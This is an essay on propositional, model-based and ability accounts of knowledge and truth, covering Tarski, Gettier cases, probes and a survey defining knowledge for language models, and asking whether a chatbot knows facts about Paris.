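# Propositional and non-propositional accounts of knowledge and truth, and how they judge whether an AI system knows anything

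## What can be true, and what it is to know

Philosophers disagree about what it is to know something and what kinds of things can be true. Many hold the propositional account, on which truth belongs to sentences or to what they express, and knowing is standing in the right relation to such a truth. On a rival, model-based account, truth is primarily a matter of how well an internal model, a structure inside a person or machine that represents part of the world, fits what it represents. On the ability account, to know is to be able to do something reliably, such as answer or act correctly. The disagreement is much older than computers, but it now matters in practice because artificial systems answer factual questions in ordinary language, and people want to judge whether those systems know what they are talking about.

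Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the capital of France is, and it answers "Paris". They then ask where the Luxembourg Garden is, and it answers that the garden is in Paris, on the left bank of the Seine. Both answers are correct, but does the chatbot know these things?

The accounts call for different checks, and an AI system could pass one and fail another. A defender of the propositional account would ask whether the system in some sense accepts that the garden is on the left bank, and whether it does so on good grounds or by luck. A defender of the model-based account would care less about that one answer than about whether something inside the system has the layout of Paris, from which the system could also work out that one walks north from the garden to reach the river. If knowing is an ability, the test is whether the system keeps answering correctly when the question changes in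 wording, language or purpose.

Recent papers on language models, the systems behind such chatbots, disagree over nearly this example. All of them can accept that the chatbot is right about Paris, and much of their disagreement is about what would count as knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs, or knowledge of the human kind, yet treats the output "The capital of France is Paris" as a knowledge claim because it works as one for the people who read it. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025) argues that the core training technique cannot connect a chatbot's knowledge to its behaviour in conversation, and that this is why chatbots make things up. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports the view that the models' compressed representations of knowledge do not fit the standard propositional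 picture at all.

### Sentences, propositions and truth-bearers

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. The German "Schnee ist weiss" and the English "Snow is white" are different sentences, but they express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), nearly everyone who believes in propositions holds that they are what is true or false in the first instance, and that a sentence is true or false only because of the proposition it expresses. They also hold that propositions are what people believe, doubt and know, which is how two people with no common language can share a belief that the earth is round.

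A truth-bearer is anything that can be true or false. The usual candidates are sentences, statements, beliefs and propositions, and David, in *Theories of truth*, doubts that any single feature explains what it is for all of them to be true. Engel (1998), in *Propositions, sentences and statements*, notes that writers have used "proposition" for the sentence, for the sentence's meaning, for what someone says with it and for the content of a belief. He holds that a proposition, however defined, must be capable of truth or falsity and must have compositional structure, meaning that its elements determine what the whole means. For example, the proposition that Paris is the capital of France shares an element with the proposition that Paris is north of Lyon. David Lewis suspected that no one thing could do everything philosophers ask of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's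 *Propositions* quotes his phrase "a jumble of conflicting desiderata" and recommends simply stipulating a definition.

A chatbot's output is text, so on the propositional account we have to identify what it says before we can judge whether it is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this step explicit: we must first map the string of characters to its content, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and then compare that content with the world. Some critics think there is no content to map to. They think readers can interpret a chatbot's output as true or false only in the way that the American statesman Daniel Webster interpreted a face-shaped rock formation in New Hampshire as a message from God. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* sets out this position and rejects it, arguing that the outputs can have meaning and truth-value even though no chain of human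 communication connects the chatbot's use of a name to the thing named. Even if the critics are right, anyone who reads the answer about the garden as English reads something true and can use it to walk there. It is harder to say whether anything in the chatbot itself is true.

### Whether truth is a match with reality

Three theories of truth come up often. On the correspondence theory, a belief or statement is true if it corresponds to the way things are. On the coherence theory, a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence requires more than the absence of contradiction. Deflationists think that truth has no deep nature for a theory to uncover. They hold that to say it is true that Paris is the capital of France is to say little or nothing more than that Paris is the capital of France. On their view, the word "true" is useful in sentences like "Everything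 she told me was true", where the speaker cannot or does not want to repeat everything she said.

The correspondence theory of truth is the most popular among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports a 2009 survey of faculty in 99 leading philosophy departments, in which 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.8% towards deflationism, and 6.9% towards epistemic theories, which tie truth to what people could verify or justify.

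This dispute is separate from the one about truth-bearers. Deciding what kind of thing is true leaves open whether its truth consists in a match with reality. The two disputes are easy to confuse if one mistakenly assumes that philosophers who believe in propositions are concerned with words, while those who believe in models are concerned with the world.

Someone who believes in propositions can hold a strict correspondence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) illustrates one version with the singer Samuel Ramey. The proposition that Ramey sings has two constituents, Ramey and singing, joined in a certain structure. It is true if the world contains a fact with the same constituents in the same places. If there is no fact made up of Ramey and dancing, the proposition that Ramey dances is false. A true proposition therefore matches a fact part by part,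 much as someone who favors maps would say a good map matches a city. Someone who believes in propositions can also be a deflationist and think that talk of such matching adds nothing.

Early correspondence accounts of truth applied to more than sentences. Carneades, a Greek sceptic of the second century BC, reportedly taught that a presentation, roughly an appearance in the mind, is true when it accords with the object presented. Thomas Aquinas defined truth as the equation of thing and intellect. Philoponus, a late ancient commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which is found between the shoe and the foot rather than in either one. In the modern propositional version, propositions mirror reality, whereas on some older views ideas resembled it.

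Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, points out that one can hold both that truth is correspondence with facts and that facts depend on minds, as the idealist J. M. E. McTaggart did. So the correspondence theory does not by itself settle how independent of us the world is, and the model-based account is not the only one that gives the world a serious role.

The propositional and model-based accounts disagree about which truth-bearer is primary. A primary bearer is true in its own right, while a secondary one derives its truth from a primary one, much as food is called healthy because it helps to make organisms healthy. On the usual propositional view, a sentence derives its truth from a proposition. On the model-based account, it derives its truth from a model, and "The garden is on the left bank" counts as true because of how some model of Paris fits Paris.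 Someone could consistently accept one theory of truth for propositions and another for models, and the two accounts conflict only when each treats its own truth-bearer as primary.

They also differ on whether truth comes in degrees. Most philosophers take a proposition to be either true or false. But a map of Paris that has every street right and puts a fountain ten metres from where it stands is more accurate than some maps and less accurate than others. This contrast is real but not perfectly sharp. H. H. Joachim, a coherence theorist writing in 1906, thought that any individual judgement was true only to a degree. A propositional philosopher can also reply that the slightly wrong map conveys many true propositions and a few false ones. The strength of that reply depends on whether a list of sentences can capture everything a map conveys.

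To hold that models can be true, the model-based account must also explain what makes them models of one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the familiar candidates for truth-bearer are all meaningful, and so make a claim about what the world is like. A damp patch on a ceiling may happen to have the outline of France, but it is not true of France, because it makes no claim about anything.

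### Knowing that, knowing how, and knowing a place

English uses the verb "know" for several conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the division that introductory courses teach: knowing that something is the case, for instance that Turin is in Italy; knowing how to do something, such as play the piano or make a pie; and acquaintance, the way people know their mothers, friends and pets.

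French uses *savoir* for knowing facts and *connaître* for knowing people and places, so a Parisian *sait* that Paris is the capital and *connaît* Paris. German uses *wissen* and *kennen* in much the same way. But these verbs do not separate every kind of knowledge a philosopher might want to distinguish, since French also uses *savoir* for knowing how to swim.

Most philosophers would classify knowing where the garden is as knowing that something is the case, although it looks like knowing a place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), someone who knows whether the shop is open, or who won the election, knows the proposition that answers the question. Knowing where the garden is would then mean knowing, of some location, that the garden is there. A person who walks through the garden every morning also knows the garden itself, and may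 be able to lead a visitor there without being able to name any street on the way.

Acquaintance and model-based knowledge are both non-propositional, but they are quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* lists objects, shades of colour and facts among the things philosophers have thought a person can be acquainted with, and notes that such things cannot be true or false. A model, however, can be wrong. A person can also have an excellent model of a city they have never visited. Similarly, a chatbot has never visited the Luxembourg Garden, so any case for saying that it knows where the garden is does not rest on acquaintance in the everyday sense.

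People sometimes set a very low bar for knowledge. The philosopher John Hawthorne asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and suggests that the right number may be the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. By that standard, a chatbot that answers "Paris" would seem to know the capital of France. But even this low standard is meant to require true belief, and while we take for granted that a student's sincere answer expresses a belief, we can't do the same for a chatbot's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore approach the question of belief by examining a system's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Examining the representations requires some idea of what goes on inside a language model.

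### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Paris". The system adds one token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?* describes the simplest procedure for choosing each token, which is to rank the possible words and add the most predictable one. Many systems instead draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

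A language model's weights are its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Training changes them in small steps to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. In ordinary use, they then stay fixed. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. At each layer, it has a long list of activations for each token, and the list for "Paris" depends on the words before it. If a model has anything that deserves to be called knowledge of Paris, it stores that knowledge in its weights and uses it through its activations when answering a question.

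This first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, even when the text is false, so a widespread misconception may be a very good prediction. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) accordingly defines a hallucination as a false factual claim in the output to which the model gave a high probability. But a network that has to predict a great deal of writing about Paris might do so best by coming to represent the city. The description of the training doesn't rule that out, and only experiments can show whether it has happened.

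After the first stage, developers train the network further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automatic check. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability come increasingly from this further training. A current chatbot still produces its text token by token, but the description "it only predicts the next word" leaves out much of how it was trained. Many current systems also take in images and use tools such as web search. If the chatbot looks up the garden on an online map, its correct answer may depend little on its weights, and one has to decide whether the possible knower is the network alone or the network together with its tools.

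To look for information inside a network, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect a few thousand statements about cities, half of them true ("Lyon is in France") and half false ("Lyon is in Spain"). They feed each statement to the model, leave the weights alone, and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. Call that list of numbers *h*. A common kind of probe computes

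p(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, until the probe sorts the labelled statements as well as it can. The researchers then try it on statements that it has not met. With equal numbers of true and false statements a guesser would get half of them right, so a score well above that means that the activations carry something that separates the true statements from the false. The list *w* picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements tending to lie further along it than false ones.

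The same method can be used for other targets. A probe with two outputs can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, so the method is as useful for looking for an internal map as for looking for accepted propositions. In both cases, a good score shows that an outside observer can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies its target. People write "Lyon is in France" more often than "Lyon is in Spain", so a probe that had learned to detect common sentences would score well on this test without detecting truth.

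## Knowledge as a relation to a true proposition

A defender of the propositional account has to explain what it is for a sentence or proposition to be true, and what is required, besides its truth, for a person to know it. The logician Alfred Tarski gave a precise account of truth in the 1930s, which is still the usual starting point. Nobody has found an equally precise account of knowledge that most philosophers accept, although they agree in many cases about whether someone knows something.

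### Tarski's definition of truth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* traces the definition to a Polish monograph of 1933, which became known abroad through a German translation. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, explained it less technically, starting from this example:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

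In "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the quoted words on the left name a sentence, while the same words on the right are about snow. The example looks trivial only because both sides are in English. Someone who doesn't know German would learn something from "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white".

The general pattern is "X is true if and only if p", where p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence. Tarski used the pattern to test definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. A definition passes if every instance of the pattern follows from it. Each instance explains what it is for one sentence to be true, but a language can have infinitely many sentences. Nobody could write all the instances down, so a definition has to generate them from a finite number of rules.

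Take a toy language with two names, "Paris" and "Lyon", one predicate, "is a capital", and the words "not" and "and". Five rules define truth for it:

1. "Paris" refers to Paris, and "Lyon" refers to Lyon.
2. A thing satisfies "is a capital" if and only if it is a capital.
3. A name followed by "is a capital" is a true sentence if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies "is a capital".
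4. For any sentence A, "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
5. For any sentences A and B, "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

By rule 5, "Paris is a capital and not (Lyon is a capital)" is true if and only if "Paris is a capital" is true and "not (Lyon is a capital)" is true. By rules 1 to 3, "Paris is a capital" is true if and only if Paris is a capital. By rule 4, "not (Lyon is a capital)" is true if and only if "Lyon is a capital" is not true, which by rules 1 to 3 means that Lyon is not a capital. So the whole sentence is true if and only if Paris is a capital and Lyon is not, which is an instance of Tarski's pattern. To find out whether it is true, one has to check the facts about France. The same five rules cover every sentence that speakers can make by adding "not" and "and", however long it is.

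In languages with words like "every", some sentences, such as "Every city is a capital", are not built from shorter sentences. Tarski therefore based his full definition of truth on satisfaction, the relation in rule 2, starting with expressions such as "x is a capital".

The toy language has no word for "true". If speakers can use a language to name its own sentences and call them true or false, they can form the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language in another, richer one. He thought everyday English was too loosely structured for an exact definition of truth, and that any definition for it could only be approximate.

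Philosophers disagree about how much all this explains. Hartry Field objected in 1972 that a rule like rule 1 doesn't explain what makes the word "Paris" refer to Paris. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to add a theory of reference, perhaps a causal one, which would have given him a correspondence theory that needs no facts. A deflationist would leave the rules as they are. Field's question also applies to chatbots. Anyone can apply rules 3 to 5 to a chatbot's sentences, but critics who find no content in its output are in effect denying that rule 1 holds for its words.

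None of the five rules mentions evidence. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever looks at it, "The coin landed heads" may be true although nobody can tell. Similarly, Tarski showed that all but the most elementary branches of mathematics contain true sentences that cannot be proved within them. On the propositional account, therefore, having good grounds is separate from being right.

### What propositions explain

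Tarski applied "true" to sentences for convenience, and he allowed that it could be extended to other things. Philosophers who extend it to propositions do so because propositions help explain several ordinary facts.

Inference is one of them. Anyone who accepts "Paris is a capital and Lyon is not" can safely conclude that Paris is a capital, and rule 5 explains why this step never leads from truth to falsehood. The step is just as safe in German or Japanese, so its safety seems to depend on what the sentences mean.

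Propositions also make sense of disagreement. If one visitor thinks that the Luxembourg Garden is on the left bank and another thinks it is not, one accepts the same proposition that the other rejects. Having different pictures of Paris would not be enough to put them in conflict, since one picture might just be more detailed. Testimony can also pass on a single proposition. A Parisian who has walked in the garden for thirty years can tell a visitor that it is on the left bank, and the visitor then knows that too, without learning the rest of what the Parisian knows about the garden.

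The explanation of error may be the most useful of these for judging an AI system. If a chatbot answers that the garden is in Paris, on the right bank, we can identify the false proposition, correct the mistake by denying it, and keep the rest of the answer.

But false beliefs have also caused trouble for accounts that rely on propositions. Around 1900 G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell held that a true proposition is the same thing as a fact. A false proposition would then have to be something just like a fact, only false, and they came to doubt that such things exist. By about 1910 they had given up propositions and treated beliefs as the things that are true or false. Russell later called propositions "curious shadowy things". Many of today's defenders of propositions avoid the problem by distinguishing them from facts, so that a false proposition is one that no fact matches. They still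 have to explain what sort of thing a proposition is.

### Justified true belief and its repairs

On a well-known definition, a person S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. Textbooks often call this the traditional analysis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers that label "a bit of a convenient fiction" because the people who spelled out the analysis were mostly its twentieth-century critics. The definition covers knowing that something is the case, though some philosophers argue that knowing how to do something is a form of the same thing.

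Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled the question than to thinking something likely. Requiring justification excludes lucky guesses, such as when someone is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and turns out to be right. It doesn't require the believer to have argued for anything. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it. Internalists think justification depends only on what is inside the person, such as their evidence. Externalists think it can also depend on facts outside the person, such as how often their way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

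Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) convinced most philosophers that a belief can be both justified and true without being knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge.

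Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would be hired. A case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 suggests that it is not enough to add that knowledge must not rest on a falsehood. Henry drives through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, and he hasn't inferred this from a falsehood. Most philosophers have judged that he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been fooled.

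Reliabilists replace justification with the requirement that the belief come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. This makes it easier to credit animals with knowledge, since an animal can have good eyesight without being able to argue for what it believes. But a generally reliable process may not be enough for knowledge. Henry has reliable eyesight when he sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

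Other philosophers require a belief to track the truth across possible situations. Robert Nozick's version, called sensitivity, requires that S would not have believed that p if p had been false. Smith fails this test because he would have held the same belief with nine coins in his own pocket. However, sensitivity seems to imply that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since a victim would also believe he wasn't one. Most epistemologists find that combination unacceptable. Ernest Sosa instead proposed safety, which requires that p be true in all nearby possibilities in which S believes it. Henry's belief looks unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a façade. It is hard to say, though, which possibilities count as nearby. Timothy Williamson, who accepts a safety requirement, thinks we may have to decide whether a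 person knows something before we can decide whether the belief is safe.

Sosa also developed an account based on intellectual virtue, or skill. An archer's shot can be skilful and hit the target without hitting it because of the skill, as when one gust of wind blows a good shot off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a belief apt if its truth is due to the believer's skill, and he identifies knowledge with apt belief. This account correctly implies that Smith lacks knowledge, since his belief was true because of what happened to be in his own pocket. Sosa accepts the unpopular verdict that Henry knows, but adds that Henry lacks a better kind of knowledge, which Sosa calls reflective.

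In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why so many repairs to the justified true belief account fail. If the added condition does not guarantee truth, a justified false belief can meet it. Altering the example so that the belief is true by luck then produces a new Gettier case. Sosa's account avoids this problem because an apt belief is true by definition. In 2000 Williamson drew a more radical lesson, that knowledge cannot be analyzed into simpler parts. He still holds that whatever one knows is true, and he uses knowledge to explain other things, such as what a person's evidence is. He defends this approach mainly by how much it helps to explain.

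The account can still be useful for judging AI systems without an agreed definition. Nearly everyone in this debate would agree that a chatbot does not know something if it is false or if the chatbot got it right by sheer luck.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Some philosophers think that even a reliable true report can fall short of knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars discussed a person who says "This is green" when looking at something green. A listener who knows that the speaker says this only in front of green things can infer that something green is there, which gives the report a kind of authority. Sellars argued that the speaker must also recognise this authority, which requires knowing that such reports, made in normal conditions, are reliable signs of green things. It follows that nobody can know a fact by observation without knowing other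 things as well.

This looks circular, since people presumably learn that their reports are reliable by observing things. Sellars replied that Jones can now remember saying "This is green" in front of green things and use those occasions as evidence, even if he did not know those facts at the time. In Sellars's view, to say that Jones knows something is to place him "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

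Robert Brandom made the same point with the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer. But a person who says "That's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured and not green, and can withdraw the claim on learning that the room has red lighting. The parrot can't do any of this. Brandom doesn't count its words as a claim, because he thinks making a claim means taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

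A reliabilist can also deny that the parrot knows, by arguing that it has no beliefs about colour. The views differ more over young children and animals, which seem to know things they could not defend. This is a serious objection to making Sellars's demand a condition on all knowledge. The demand is more plausible as a condition on a higher grade of knowledge, like the one Sosa thinks Henry lacks, and we often want that grade from a source of advice.

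### Applying the conditions to a language model

When a chatbot answers that the capital of France is Paris, the truth condition is the easy one to meet, provided that its sentence expresses a proposition at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* separates truth from support, much as the propositional account does, by defining a hallucination as an output that the evidence available to the system does not warrant. A hallucination can therefore be true by accident, and a well-supported answer can be false.

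The belief condition is harder to assess, because a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 as the next word may only be predicting how the text continues. A proposition can be worded in many ways, so a belief in it should persist when the wording changes, and it should also affect what the system says about related matters. Probes that separate true from false statements are also relevant to this condition, although a system could represent the difference without believing the true statements.

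It might be possible to know something without believing it. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who is sure he has forgotten his English history but answers most of a quiz on it correctly, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. Radford thought Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Others reply that Albert believes it without realising. If Radford is right, showing that chatbots have no beliefs would not settle whether they know anything. *The Polite Liar* avoids the question by assessing only the output. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data writes "Your package arrives Tuesday", the assertion is unjustified whatever is going on inside the chatbot.

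For an internalist, a chatbot's justification would have to come from something available to it, such as a document in the conversation or a line of reasoning. An externalist would ask how often the process that produced the answer yields true answers. The verdict depends on how one describes that process. A network may be very reliable about capital cities but poor on the side streets of small towns, and "answering a question about geography" describes what it does in both cases.

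A chatbot can also end up in Smith's position. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that this happens in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling on other programs. An agent may treat text that a model made up as an observation because the text arrived through a tool. Suppose an agent uses a tool to look up when the garden closes, and the tool is a language model that guesses. If the guess is right, the agent records a true claim that appears to have a good source, but nothing connects that source to the actual closing time.

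It is less clear whether a chatbot meets the demand for reasons. In some ways it is the reverse of Brandom's parrot, since it can draw consequences from "That's red" but, if it handles only text, has never responded to a red thing. But it can also give fluent reasons for falsehoods. A chatbot that gave up a claim when shown a good objection, and kept it when a user merely insisted, would come closer to meeting the demand. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes cases in which models act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly, and it classes these successes as luck rather than knowledge. That seems too quick, because people often misdescribe how they do things they are good at. A wrong explanation counts against the system if knowing requires being able to give one's reasons, but if knowing is a matter of skill, we would have to test whether the system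 still succeeds when the task changes.

### Five definitions tested on one model

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into formal definitions and tests, and asked philosophers and computer scientists what they thought of the definitions. Until then, many researchers had simply counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then give "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

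In these definitions, a model believes p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. The definition based on true belief alone also uses a stricter notion of belief, which requires the model to believe everything that follows from p and nothing that rules p out.

The survey had 105 respondents, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. Roughly 53 (50.4%) called themselves philosophers and 38 (36.2%) computer scientists. They read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements of the five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and ratings of 1 and 2 as disagreement.

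| Definition | When a model knows p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes it in the stricter sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it with a rationale that others can inspect | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
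| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | the model probably has true belief, in the stricter sense, about p and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The two groups were further apart on whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while among computer scientists 34% said yes and 31% said no. Asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists. Few in either group, 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists, denied that non-human entities can know things. Philosophers split almost evenly on whether knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans, with 33% for and 30% against, while computer scientists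 leaned towards a different definition, by 44% to 34%.

With groups this small, a gap of five percentage points amounts to two or three people. The wording also matters. Fierro and colleagues left the stricter notion of belief out of the survey for brevity, and they suspect that the word "useful" made people less likely to accept the definition based on prediction. Williamson requires p to be true, but the "knowledge bank" definition, a loose version of his view, does not, so the 84% were not rejecting his position. None of the five definitions states a reliability or safety condition.

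The tests follow from the definitions. For true belief, one checks the model's confidence in p, in a sample of what p implies, and in statements that conflict with p. The test for successful prediction is similar but covers only relevant consequences and tolerates some failures. For justified true belief, one traces the answer to training data that states p, or obtains a chain of reasoning and checks its steps. Intellectual virtue is the hardest to test. One proposal is to trace the answer to its training data and use a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable data from unreliable data. If the answer comes from a trustworthy document in the conversation, one would instead have to show that the model really used the document. The paper recommends against the knowledge-bank definition because it makes knowing p hard to distinguish from simply stating p.

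For example, the team asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the test for true belief. It passed the test for justified true belief because its step-by-step explanation was sound and even included the fact that platypuses are egg-laying mammals. It also passed the test for successful prediction because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

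The same answers count as knowledge on two definitions and not on a third. They fail the third only if "Mammals do not lay eggs" is read as a claim about every mammal. Many people would say the same sentence, remember the platypus when asked, and see no contradiction. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so a strict version of the test would also leave people with almost no knowledge. The definition based on prediction is less strict and, as Fierro and colleagues note, closer to how researchers already evaluate models, although 60% of the philosophers disagreed with it.

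The study dates from 2024 and tested one small model, so its result is weak evidence about the much stronger systems of 2026. Later work has mostly examined single conditions for knowledge. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested belief by treating a model's confidence as a degree of belief, which should change with the evidence as probability theory prescribes. Models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. These results count against treating a model's confidence as a rational degree of belief. They are weaker evidence that models lack beliefs, since irrelevant information also sways people.

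Suzgun and colleagues introduced a benchmark in 2025 that tests whether models can tell belief from knowledge in the people they talk to. They found that models often fail to acknowledge that a user believes something when the belief is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) explains that the model checks the claim and corrects it when the question was only what the user believes. A system could make this mistake and still have true, well-founded beliefs about Paris, but it would be less able to take part in the practice Brandom describes, in which people keep track of what others are committed to as well as what is true.

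## Truth as the fit between a model and the world

The definitions that Fierro and colleagues tested apply to one proposition at a time, such as that platypuses lay eggs, whereas defenders of the model-based account start with a whole internal model. Someone who knows Paris well can say how to walk from the Luxembourg Garden to the river, which bridge is nearest, and what to do if that bridge is closed. Defenders of the account hold that all these answers come from one internal model and are right because the model fits the city. They therefore need to explain what fit is and how to measure it.

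### A map of four towns

In *Learning and Representation* (2017), the psychologist Randy Gallistel defines a representation as a "functioning homomorphism", a definition he developed with Adam King. A homomorphism is a partial sameness of form between two systems, so that relations and processes in one parallel those in the other. It is functioning if the representing system uses this parallel in dealing with the thing it represents.

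Suppose that four towns stand at the corners of a rectangle. B is 40 km east of A, C is 30 km north of B, and D is 30 km north of A. A delivery robot stores a pair of numbers for each town: (0, 0) for A, (4.1, 0) for B, (4, 3) for C and (0, 2.9) for D. One unit stands for 10 km. Write *m*(x) for the pair of numbers that stands for town x. The robot's map preserves the structure of distances to the extent that, for any two towns x and y,

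distance from x to y ≈ 10 × distance from *m*(x) to *m*(y).

A second robot has a distorted map that swaps B and C, placing A at (0, 0), B at (4, 3), C at (4, 0) and D at (0, 3).

| Pair of towns | True distance (km) | Good map (km) | Distorted map (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 41 | 50 |
| A and C | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| A and D | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| B and C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B and D | 50 | 50.2 | 40 |
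| C and D | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| **Average error** | | **0.4** | **6.7** |

The difference matters when the robots use their maps. The shortest round trip through all four towns is A–B–C–D–A, at 140 km, and the robot with the good map finds it. On the distorted map, A–C–B–D–A appears to be 140 km, but a robot that takes it will drive 160 km.

The pair (0, 0) alone is neither right nor wrong about town A, because adding 7 to every number in the good map would leave all its distances unchanged. Only the whole map can fit or fail to fit. We also have to decide which relations it should preserve. A perfect mirror image of the region would have an average error of zero in this table, but a robot using it would turn left where it should turn right.

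Gallistel also requires a causal connection between the symbols and what they stand for. His simplest example is dead reckoning, by which insects and other animals find their way home. The animal's brain keeps a running total of its movements. If an ant walks 3 m east and then 4 m north, the total is (3, 4), and the nest is 5 m away in the opposite direction. Each addition in the brain corresponds to a movement across the ground. If the stored total shrank while the ant sat still, the brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home.

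The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), adds that a system must be able to use such a representation even when it is receiving no signals from the target, as when the robot plans its route in the garage. These conditions exclude a damp patch shaped like France, since nothing uses the patch to find its way around France. Whether they exclude every accidental match is less clear, because structural matches are very common.

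### Reasoning in models

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues that people should do their most careful reasoning in models rather than in sentences. He argues against Bayesian epistemology, in which an ideal reasoner assigns every proposition a probability of being true and updates it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Ngo accepts this method for cases where we have already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one is exactly true. But he thinks that most of the work in science is building good models in the first place, and that even the best models are not exactly true.

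Some everyday statements are hard to classify as simply true or false. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" is probably true as an approximation and false as an exact measurement. In an example Ngo borrows from the writer David Chapman, someone says there is water in the refrigerator and, when asked where, answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Ngo's preference for models comes from the philosophy of science. The syntactic view treats a scientific theory as a set of sentences, while the semantic view treats it as the set of models in which those sentences are true. Ngo illustrates the difference with three axioms from geometry: exactly one line passes through any two points, any two lines share exactly one point, and there are four points of which no three lie on one line. Infinitely many structures satisfy these axioms. The smallest has seven points and seven lines,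 with three points on each line. On the semantic view, the theory is the set of these structures, and we can ask how closely some part of the world resembles one of them.

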